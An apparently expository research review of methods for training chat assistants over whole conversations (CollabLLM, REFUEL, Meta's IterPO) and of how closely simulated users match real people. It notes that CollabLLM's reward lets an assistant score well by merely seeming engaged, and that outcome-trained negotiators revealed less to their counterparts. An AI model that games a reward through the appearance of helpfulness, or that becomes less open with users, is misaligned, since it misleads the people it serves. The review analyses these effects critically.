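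A reward model also avoids the problem of training on another model's replies, because it can score the policy's current ones. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from another collection. When the policy generated new replies throughout training, its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for an established reward model. When all the replies came from the starting model, the average reached only 58.6. The largest gains were on the two chat benchmarks, which GPT-4o-mini judged.

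The printed instructions for the sorting step allow the language model to assess the assistant's reply itself when a follow-up is unclear, and to label it positive or negative on that basis. An unknown share of the "user feedback" is therefore a language model's opinion, much like the judge scores in single-turn training.

### Clarifying questions, and the missing comparison

Both methods look one message ahead, which could cause problems with clarifying questions. In the cover letter example, the assistant might ask about the applicant's experience, and the user might answer, "Five years in a bakery." A model that sees this answer in advance would just write the letter, so it would assign the question a lower probability. Self-distillation would then teach the assistant not to ask, even though the user was happy to answer. Meta's rewrites carry a similar risk, because Jin and colleagues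 count a message that adds clarification as a retry with feedback. The rewrite would mention the bakery, and the assistant would learn to supply details the user hasn't given yet. Filters might catch some of these cases, but neither paper tests for the problem.

Neither group compared its method with training on simulated rollouts. Both used simulated users in side experiments, but only to react to single replies. In ETH Zurich's experiment, a simulated user that always preferred short, casual answers commented on each reply from Qwen3-4B. After 50 comments, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. Qwen3-8B served as both the simulated user and the judge. Unlike real users, such a user comments on exactly the quality being tested every time.

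Li and colleagues measured this difference by having a language model check whether each piece of feedback was relevant, correct about the fault, specific and actionable. Simulated users met all four conditions in 97.0% of MemoryBench tasks, and real WildChat users in 50.4%. Matching the two sets by type of task hardly changed the result (96.7% and 54.0%). A simulator therefore gives the assistant about twice as much usable criticism per task, but an assistant trained only with simulated users has had little preparation for the half or so of real feedback that fails at least one condition.

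## CollabLLM: scoring a reply by the simulated conversation that follows

RLHI and self-distillation both risk teaching an assistant to skip a question that the user would have been glad to answer. CollabLLM, a training method from Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, aims to teach assistants to ask. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that assistants guess what users want because developers reward them for the next reply alone. As in the cover letter example, such rewards favour guessing over asking, and the user then spends several messages correcting the guess. CollabLLM instead simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the reply based on how the conversation turns out.

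In *Building the Future of Collaborative AI*, Wu and Galley (2025) use a journalist's first attempt to buy groceries through Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to illustrate the problem. He expected it to ask where he lived and which shop he used, but it started looking for milk in Des Moines, Iowa. Wu and Galley don't think asking is always better, since questions that make no progress waste the user's time.

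### An earlier test with factual questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, had already judged questions by the answers they led to. They suspected that models guess instead of asking because of how people rate replies for training. Raters compare candidate replies without seeing what happens next, so they can't tell whether a question would have led to a better answer.

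The study used factual queries that people had typed into Google, for which annotators had supplied the possible answers. "Who is the highest paid football player?" has one answer for soccer and another for American football. Each possible answer stands for one simulated user. When the assistant asks a question, each simulated user responds in line with the answer it is looking for, and the assistant then answers the original query. The score is

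score = simulated users who get the answer they expected ÷ all simulated users

An immediate answer about soccer satisfies one of two users and scores 0.5. Asking which sport the user means can satisfy both and score 1. DPO then trains the model toward the higher-scoring reply in each pair, or toward the immediate answer if the scores are tied, which discourages pointless questions.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ranked the same candidate questions with Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They used 1,960 queries, with GPT-4 as the user, to test models that always began by asking a question. They measured F1, which combines the share of expected answers that a system finds with the share of its answers that are right.

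| Model | Questions ranked by Starling | Questions ranked by simulated later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead may not explain the whole gain. The simulated method ranked the questions with access to the correct answers, which Starling lacked. The simulated users also had the answers, unlike most people who type a factual question into Google. Zhang and colleagues rejected any user reply that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. Hints might explain why questions helped even on queries with only one answer, where Llama 2 scored 38.3 after training on simulated later turns and 25.4 when it answered without asking a question.

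Learning when to ask a question was harder than learning what to ask. When a version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer, its choice matched annotators' judgments of whether the query was ambiguous 53.7% of the time. Random choices that asked equally often matched 52.1% of the time.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

CollabLLM applies the idea to longer tasks. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *m* a candidate reply, *g* the user's goal and *f* a possible continuation. The "multiturn-aware reward" of the reply is

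MR(*m*) = E[*R*(*h*, *m*, *f* | *g*)]

where *R* scores a whole conversation and E means the average over the ways this one might continue. Simulating every continuation to its end would cost too much. Wu and colleagues sample three, stop each after at most two more exchanges, and average the three scores. Scoring one reply can therefore take six simulated user messages and six further assistant replies, none of which single-turn training needs.

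The score of each continuation has three parts:

*R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the resulting document, program or answer with a reference. The token count measures how much the user has to read and write, and a judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The penalty factor λ is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths. At λ = 0.0005, the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, and the average maths conversation was still longer than that after training.

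Suppose a user writes, "I need to write about how optimism can improve our well-being." The assistant can draft an article right away or ask what tone the user wants. The numbers below are invented, with λ = 0.0001.

| Reply | Task success | Tokens | Penalty | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, continuation 1 | 0.36 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Draft, continuation 2 | 0.30 | 2,600 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
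| Draft, continuation 3 | 0.33 | 2,300 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Question, continuation 1 | 0.42 | 1,400 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 1.08 |
| Question, continuation 2 | 0.40 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Question, continuation 3 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

The draft's reward is (0.56 + 0.54 + 0.40) ÷ 3 = 0.50, and the question's is (1.08 + 1.15 + 0.80) ÷ 3 = 1.01. Training therefore favours the question, even though the user answered it vaguely in the third continuation and got a poor article. The articles written after the question are hardly better on average (0.34 against 0.33). Of the 0.51-point gap in reward, 0.40 comes from interactivity and 0.10 from shorter conversations. With these weights, an assistant can raise its reward substantially by seeming engaged.

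This reward is more precise than a single score for a whole conversation, which gives every reply equal credit. CollabLLM compares candidate replies to the same conversation history, so a difference in reward reflects the reply and what followed it, plus random variation from using three samples.

In one of the paper's coding examples, the choice of reward changed how two replies compared. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One reply supplied code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the library version, the splitting method and error handling. When a judge model rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness, the code scored higher. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because one had incorrect code and the other had none. With a two-exchange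 look-ahead, the reply that asked questions scored clearly higher, because the user's answers led to a program that passed every test.

### A simulated user who answers questions

The simulated user in that example responded to every question the assistant asked. It was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, prompted to play the user. For writing tasks, the prompt contains the conversation so far, a description of what the user wants, and a "goal document", which is a finished text that would satisfy the user.

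The simulated user's instructions include several human weaknesses. It should save effort by making vague or incomplete demands early on, such as asking for an essay on climate change without giving a length or mentioning references. It should sometimes misspell words or get facts wrong, such as writing "climate chnge" or giving the year 2099 instead of 2009. If it knows little about the subject, it may fail to notice the assistant's errors. It should also mention personal preferences and avoid small talk. Before each message, the simulated user reasons privately in writing about how the assistant's work differs from the goal document. It ends the conversation when it is satisfied or decides that the assistant can't help further.

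The instruction in the prompt that matters most for clarifying questions tells the simulated user to "provide the necessary information" if the assistant asks for details. In the cover letter example, asking was worthwhile only if more than half of users answered. This prompt pushes the answer rate towards 100%, and the vague openings usually leave something to ask about.

The goal document also gives the simulated user unusually clear wishes. Wu and colleagues want to help people who start with only a rough idea of what they need, but their simulated user already has the finished article and holds back the details. A question such as "What tone would you like?" therefore has a definite answer, whereas a real person may not know the answer until they see a draft.

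### Offline and online training

Training starts offline, with stored conversations in which GPT-4o plays the assistant and GPT-4o-mini plays the user. At each turn GPT-4o writes several replies, and the multiturn-aware reward ranks them. The highest-ranked reply stays in the conversation, together with the first user message from its simulated continuation, and the process repeats. For each kind of task, Wu and colleagues built 500 training conversations averaging about five turns.

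CollabLLM trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the best replies in these conversations and another with DPO on pairs of high- and low-ranked replies. The rankings were noisy, at least for code, where preferred replies had an average reward of 0.494 and rejected ones 0.207, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.76.

In the online stage, Llama writes the candidate replies and takes part in the simulated continuations, so the rewards depend on Llama's own later replies. Wu and colleagues trained the imitation model further with PPO and the DPO model with more DPO. A later version for the open-source training library verl, described in verl's *Recipe* (2025), uses GRPO instead.

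The offline stage also has a history mismatch. GPT-4o wrote the earlier assistant replies, so Llama learns to continue conversations guided by a stronger model. But the stored user messages respond to the replies that precede them, unlike the user messages in Meta's rewritten logs.

### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues tested the models on three tasks, none of which came from logged chats, with GPT-4o-mini again playing the user. In the writing task, the user wanted an article like one of 100 from the website Medium, and a program measured the overlap in wording with the original (the BLEU score). The coding task had 600 problems with automatic tests, and the maths task had 200 hard competition problems whose answers a judge model checked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity.

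The comparison models were Llama-3.1-8B without the new training and the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions and make suggestions.

| Task and measure | Llama | Llama, told to ask | CollabLLM, PPO | CollabLLM, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: overlap with article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Writing: tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Writing: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 92.0 |
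| Code: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,350 | 1,310 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Maths: tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,590 | 2,370 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the better comparison model. In maths, correct answers rose from 25 to 33 out of 200, a difference that could easily be luck. The code gain is about as uncertain, though performance improved on all three tasks. Interactivity increased far more, but the judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". Interactivity was also part of the training reward, so the increase shows that the model learned to do what the reward favoured but doesn't establish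 that users want it.

A second experiment isolated the effect of looking ahead. Wu and colleagues trained six versions of the assistant for the writing task, some with rewards that considered one, two or three further exchanges and others with rewards for the immediate reply only. One of the immediate-reply rewards used the same combination of task success, length and interactivity as the look-ahead rewards. They report that looking ahead improved all three measures, but it changed the assistant's manner much more than the finished article. Interactivity ranged from about 0.54 to 0.70 across the six versions, while BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by no more than about 0.01.

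Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on the coding task would ask for clarification when a query about a short story was ambiguous and answer directly when it was clear. The model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous queries, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%, so it asked nearly three times as many unnecessary questions.

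Whether that is an improvement depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If a share *q* of them are, and a needless question is as bad as a missing one, training changes the share of correct choices by

36.6*q* − 18.1(1 − *q*)

percentage points. The result is positive only when *q* is above about a third. Training helped in this test, where Wu and colleagues weighted the two kinds of query equally, but it would hurt an assistant whose users mostly make clear requests.

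### What people thought of it

For the human study, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the help of one randomly assigned assistant, without knowing which it was. The assistant was either the original Llama, Llama with the prompt to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants first made notes on their topic, then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant and rated the result from 1 to 10. They earned $10 per conversation, which took 28 minutes on average, including breaks.

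Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document "very good" (9 or 10), compared with 39.3% of those who used the original Llama. The paper's headline figure, a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, is the difference between these two percentages. Participants also finished 10.4% sooner with CollabLLM than with the original Llama, and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted version. Some found the prompted version repetitive, and one user of the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Some users also criticized CollabLLM, including one who had to repeat information they had already given.

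The average ratings differed much less. On the ten-point scale, CollabLLM beat the better of the other two assistants by 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, according to a blog post about Microsoft's *CollabLLM*. A small shift in the average can move many ratings from 8 to 9, which would make the difference in "very good" ratings look more impressive. The groups were also small: the published percentages fit 33 of 58 people for CollabLLM and 24 of 61 for the original Llama. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 17.6 percentage points runs from about 0 to 35.

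The study still provides evidence that the simulator-trained assistant worked better for people than the model it started from, at least for this kind of writing. But the participants resembled the simulated user in ways that ordinary users may not. They had instructions to share their notes gradually and to make a genuine effort, for instance by answering the assistant's questions. They had also agreed to stay for eight exchanges as part of the job, whereas most WildChat conversations end after one. This gives a clear advantage to an assistant that opens with questions.

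The study also can't show whether simulated rollouts beat logged conversations. Microsoft describes the original Llama as a baseline "trained with single-turn rewards", and *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out that it had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that was part of Meta's general training. Nobody had trained this baseline further on logged conversations, or rewarded it for the mix of task success, brevity and interactivity used to train CollabLLM. CollabLLM had extra training, including on examples written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Imitating those examples raised the interactivity score for writing from 46 to 68 before any online reinforcement learning. Some of what participants liked may therefore have come from GPT-4o or from the reward for interactivity, and single-turn training could include both.

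A fair test would train two copies of Llama from the same starting point, one on single replies to logged prefixes and the other on simulated conversations, with the same judge and reward, and have people use both. Wu and colleagues came closest with a version rewarded only for its immediate reply, but they did not train it on logged chats or test it with people. The benefit of a prompted simulator may also depend on the setting. Suh and colleagues later trained an assistant with a simulator that, like CollabLLM's, was told to "avoid being too detailed". In their study of 283 people, that assistant won only 51% of comparisons with the model it had started from.

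## REFUEL: training on the assistant's own conversation history

CollabLLM differed from the Llama model it started from in several ways at once, so we can't tell from its results which change helped. An earlier paper, *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025; first posted in October 2024), comes closer to isolating one of these differences, the history mismatch. Its experiment trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations whose earlier assistant replies came either from a dataset or from the model itself. REFUEL, the paper's own method, uses the model's replies. These models are now old, and later groups have retested the question with mixed results.

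### How REFUEL works

REFUEL learns from pairs of conversations that are identical up to a certain turn. It builds each pair as follows:

1. Take an opening request from the dataset, pick a conversation length of one to five turns at random, and pick a random turn within it.
2. Let the policy talk with a simulated user until the conversation reaches that length.
3. Go back to the chosen turn, have the policy write a second reply to the same user message, and continue from there to the end.
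4. Score both complete conversations with a reward model.
5. Adjust the policy so that its preference between the two replies matches the difference between the two scores.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulates the user. Its prompt includes the dialogue so far and the line "What question would you ask next?" Unlike CollabLLM's simulated user, it has no goal document and no option to end the conversation, so it always generates another question.

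The method tries to learn the Q-value of a reply. This is the score the conversation will get on average if the policy gives that reply now and then carries on as it normally would:

Q(*s*, *y*) = E[final score | reply *y* to prefix *s*, then the policy's usual replies to the end]

A single simulated continuation gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of this number. CollabLLM's reward estimates something similar from three shorter continuations.

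Gao and colleagues want a new policy that favours replies with high Q-values without moving too far from the old one. This problem has a known solution:

π_new(*y* | *s*) = π_old(*y* | *s*) × exp(η Q(*s*, *y*)) ÷ Z(*s*)

The constant η controls the size of the step, and Z(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z(*s*) would mean summing over every possible reply. But two replies to the same prefix share the same Z(*s*), so it disappears when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. REFUEL then puts the observed scores *r* and *r*′ in place of the Q-values and minimises the squared error:

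loss = { (1/η) [ln(π_new(*y*) ÷ π_old(*y*)) − ln(π_new(*y*′) ÷ π_old(*y*′))] − (*r* − *r*′) }²

In the cover letter example, asking leads to 9 points and drafting to 6. With η = 0.5, the loss starts at (0 − 3)² = 9 and falls to (2.77 − 3)² ≈ 0.05 once asking is twice as likely as before and drafting is half as likely.

If only 70% of simulated users answer, asking earns 7.2 points on average. Squared error is smallest at the average, so over many pairs the policy moves toward a difference of 1.2 points. REFUEL therefore doesn't need PPO's extra network, which takes so much memory that Gao and colleagues left PPO out of their comparison.

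The REFUEL paper also proves that the method can roughly match any policy whose conversations its training data covers, if the errors in the fit are small. The guarantee doesn't extend to strategies that the policy being trained never tries.

### Where each method got its conversations

The comparison methods differ in who wrote the history, who wrote the replies under comparison, and whether the score counts later turns.

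| Method | Earlier assistant replies | Replies compared | Turn trained | Does the score count later turns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, offline | Dataset | Dataset | Last | No |
| Last turn, mixed | Dataset | Policy | Last | No |
| Last turn, online | Policy | Policy | Last | No |
| Any turn, mixed | Dataset | Policy | Random | Yes |
| REFUEL | Policy | Policy | Random | Yes |

"Last turn, mixed" is nearly the same as single-turn training, except it uses only the final user message of each dialogue instead of every prefix. "Any turn, mixed" starts from a dataset history and then continues with the simulated user, much like the short rollouts from logged prefixes that Suh and colleagues propose. The dialogues came from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks and general chat.

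Gao and colleagues ran the four comparison methods with three learning rules: DPO, RLOO (which compares a reply's reward with those of other samples) and REBEL, which they had developed earlier. The REBEL versions are the fairest comparison because REFUEL uses the same update.

### Win rates by turn

For the test, each model held five-turn conversations with the same Llama simulator on 500 held-out prompts. GPT-4 judged them against conversations with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won at each turn. For the comparison methods, it shows the REBEL versions.

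| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, offline | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Last turn, mixed | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last turn, online | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, mixed | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, two rounds | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
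| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to the history mismatch, since both methods train only the last reply. The model trained on dataset histories led by 4.8 points at the first turn. Over the next four turns, the model trained on its own histories led by 0.4, 2.6, 6.0 and 9.4 points. This lead grew as conversations got longer, at least with this learning rule. With DPO it grew more slowly, from 0.6 to 3.6 points. With RLOO it was between 3.6 and 6.2 points from the second turn on, with no steady growth. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small differences at a single turn mean little.

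Looking ahead mattered about as much as training on the model's own histories. Gao and colleagues write that training on those histories consistently beat training on the dataset's, but this holds only when the two methods look equally far ahead. "Any turn, mixed" used dataset histories but tied with "last turn, online" on average, and beat it 50.2 to 48.0 under RLOO. REFUEL, which looks ahead and trains on the model's own histories, had the best average of the trained models. It also beat the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama at the fourth and fifth turns, though it was well behind over the whole conversation.

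Two other differences between the methods could explain part of the widening gap. UltraInteract has few long dialogues, so 54% of the examples for the mixed methods had a single turn and only 3% had five. For REFUEL and "last turn, online", each length from one to five turns made up about a fifth of the examples. The models trained on their own histories therefore saw about six times as many five-turn conversations and far fewer single-turn ones, which could by itself make them worse at the first turn and better at the fifth.

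The user's turns changed too. When a policy generates its own history, the simulator writes the user's turns, and the same simulator wrote them in the test. The "last turn, mixed" model was trained without that simulator.

### The same test with questions written in advance

A second experiment replaced the simulator with user messages from existing dialogues, kept in their original order regardless of what the assistant replied. As with Meta's rewritten logs, a message may no longer fit the reply before it, but this way both kinds of training use the same user messages. GPT-4 again compared 500 conversations with those of the original Llama, this time judging each conversation as a whole.

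| Method (REBEL versions) | Anthropic's dialogues | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn, mixed | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| Last turn, online | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| Any turn, mixed | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

In Anthropic's dialogues, where people had written the user's messages, switching to the model's own histories added 0.6 points when training covered only the last reply, a difference that could easily be due to chance. REFUEL still came first on both collections. However, only 2.2% of Anthropic's dialogues and 0.3% of UltraInteract's had five turns after filtering, so the experiment provides little evidence about long conversations.

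### When stored histories may be good enough

Wang, Yuan and colleagues at Fudan University repeated the comparison with a newer model in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026). They found that training on the model's own histories helped with maths but, with a prompted simulator, made the model worse at editing documents than training on fixed histories did. A policy can only generate its own history if something plays the user, so removing the history mismatch introduces the simulator gap.

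Stored histories have also worked well in programming. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write a program, see one failed test and try again. The researchers collected attempts of up to three turns just once, cut them into prefixes, and trained the model to write only the next program. By its fourth attempt, their version of Qwen3-8B solved 34.9% of the problems on LiveCodeBench. Another group had reported 30.5% and 33.1% for two methods that generate whole multi-turn attempts throughout training. The training data differed, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled comparison.

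The REFUEL analysis gives two conditions under which this shortcut should work. The model must be able to repair a bad attempt in its next reply, and the policy must stay close to the model that wrote the histories. In the REFUEL experiments, a fine-tuned version of the same model wrote them. A chat assistant trained on WildChat doesn't reliably meet either condition, because GPT-3.5 wrote most of the replies in that dataset and a later reply can't repair a bad one if the user has already left.

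The mismatch may still matter less in everyday chat than this suggests. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that, in real conversations, models often answered about as well with a shortened history as with the full one. GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with human annotators at least 90% of the time. Many follow-up messages contained enough instruction for the model to answer without seeing its own earlier replies. In those cases, it hardly matters who wrote the replies. The mismatch should do more harm where each turn builds on the last, as in a long proof or a document under revision.

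### Meta's Iterative PPO

REFUEL has to simulate the rest of the conversation for every reply it scores. Iterative PPO, which Meta published in November 2025, avoids this by learning to predict how conversations turn out. The current version of the paper, *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), uses GRPO instead of PPO and calls the method IterPO.

In each round of IterPO, the developers deploy the current policy and collect a batch of conversations, each with a final score. They then train a Q-function, a model that takes a conversation prefix and a reply and predicts the conversation's final score. Next, they run an ordinary single-turn update. The policy generates eight replies to each logged prefix, the Q-function scores them, and GRPO raises the probability of the better ones. The developers then deploy the updated policy and begin the next round.

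This method needs no user simulator. It also keeps the history mismatch small, because the policy generated the replies in the latest batch and users were responding to them.

If 70% of users in the logs answered the cover letter question, the Q-function would learn to score asking at 7.2 and drafting at 6. In a GRPO group of two drafts and two questions, the average is 6.6 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so each question gets an advantage of +1 and each draft gets −1. Ordinary single-turn training gave them the opposite signs, though the policy writes one reply at a time in both cases. A single-turn update can therefore optimise for later turns, as long as its reward includes an estimate of how they will go.

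### What Meta proved and tested

The central theorem concerns an ideal case. It assumes that the Q-function is exactly right about the old policy, and that after any prefix the new policy's replies have at least as high a Q-value on average as the old policy's. The new policy then does at least as well over whole conversations. The proof rests on a standard identity:

value of new policy − value of old policy = E[average Q of new replies − average Q of old replies] ÷ (1 − γ)

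E is the average over the prefixes that the new policy reaches, and the discount γ, a number below 1, shrinks a reward for each turn it is delayed. If the term in brackets is never negative, neither is the left side.

In practice, Q-functions have errors. A second theorem limits the damage these errors can do but doesn't guarantee improvement. If the Q-function is off by at most ε and GRPO works perfectly, the new policy could be worse than the old one by up to 2ε ÷ (1 − γ). At Meta's setting of γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.2, which is large compared with the scores below. A penalty for drifting from the old policy would improve this limit, but the experiments didn't use one.

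Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation games. Qwen2.5-7B played both sides, but only one side learned. Each of the four rounds produced 400 conversations, and a program scored the final deal. The key comparison was with an otherwise identical method that rewarded a reply only if the deal closed at that turn. The scores below are for new scenarios and include the discount for slow deals.

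| Game | Untrained | Reward for the current turn only | Reward that includes later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing a five-issue project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

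Rewarding later turns clearly helped in two games, one about dividing books, hats and balls and the other about a five-issue project. It made almost no difference when the model was selling an item or dividing camping supplies. The table shows each method's best round. By the fourth round, IterPO's score in the project game had dropped to 0.51, below the 0.55 of the method that ignored later turns.

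Rewarding the model for the final deal also changed how it negotiated. Claude Sonnet 4 compared conversations from before and after training and found that the model playing a recruiter revealed its private priorities in 10.7% of job negotiations, down from 24.7%. Withholding priorities is sensible bargaining, but the drop also shows that a policy trained on outcomes may become less open with the person it is talking to.

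None of these baselines trained with a live simulator, so the experiments don't show whether IterPO can match REFUEL or CollabLLM. Ordinary chat would also be a harder setting, because most users leave without any sign of whether they got what they wanted. A program can read the price off a sales agreement, but a judge model or a user rating would have to supply the final score for a chat. If the deployed assistant never asks about the applicant's experience, the Q-function also has no data on what happens when it does.

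## How closely simulated users match people

A simulated user can answer a question that the deployed assistant never asks, but the answer is informative only if people would respond in much the same way. Several groups have compared simulated users with real ones. Suh and colleagues directly tested whether training with a more realistic simulator produces a better assistant. This is a separate question because an unrealistic simulator could still teach the right habit, as an overly cooperative one could in the cover letter example.

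### 451 people in place of a simulated customer

τ-bench tests customer-service agents, which are language models that can look up and change records in an airline's or a shop's database. Usually another language model plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants, and a program checks the database at the end. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. In three separate batches, these people worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer.

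Their index of similarity to real users averages six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: writing style, how customers give out information, how they handle clarification and doubt, and how they react to problems. A program counts features such as the share of messages containing "please" or "thanks", and scores each feature by

similarity = 2 × the smaller value ÷ (simulator's value + people's value) × 100

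GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 ≈ 48. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, at five levels of task difficulty. The last score compares how the simulator and people answered a survey about the agent.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4 | UserLM-8B |
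|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 32.6 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.9 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 46.6 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 44.9 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 62.0 |

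People score 92.7 instead of 100 because one batch of people differs somewhat from another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, and about two thirds of its shortfall comes from writing style and survey ratings. Those two may matter less for training, because an assistant can cope with too many thank-yous and developers often use a separate judge model for the scoring. A simulated customer who volunteers everything is a bigger problem, because the assistant then has no reason to ask questions.

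In one retail task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same facts in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one and moved on to another request. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, compared with 7.3% of people's.

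Such customers are easier to serve. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people but higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%.

The simulators also gave more favorable ratings than people did. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the same conversations as the human participants. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human-like, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. It gave slightly lower ratings than people only on whether the agent had completed the task. The results from τ-bench's own program also often differed from people's opinions. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures.

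The index could understate the true gap. The participants were paid to play customers and had no refund of their own at stake. A GPT-5 judge also removed conversations in which they had made too little effort, which probably excluded some of the terse, impatient behaviour that simulators lack. The word counts are also crude, since the score for reactions to problems includes angry words anywhere in a conversation, even if the agent has made no mistake.

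Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Their study included participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

### Stronger models and better prompts

More capable models did not reliably simulate people better. OpenAI's models improved, from 62.1 on the index for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's got worse, from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest score of the 18 proprietary models, below the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 69.5, higher than all the Claude models. A likely reason is that developers train these models to be thorough, patient and agreeable, which makes them better assistants but less realistic as simulated customers.

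Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a human user on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

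Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *RealUserSim*. With default instructions, their simulators matched real users' style only 6–8% of the time, and hand-written instructions about behaviour pushed the models into unnatural extremes. CollabLLM's simulated user relies on such hand-written instructions, so it may well exaggerate the behaviour it is told to show.

### How to make a fine-tuned simulator

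*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM, a fine-tuned user simulator from Microsoft. Training on logs normally teaches a model to write the assistant's replies. The researchers instead trained UserLM to write the user's messages, with the assistant's replies as part of the input.

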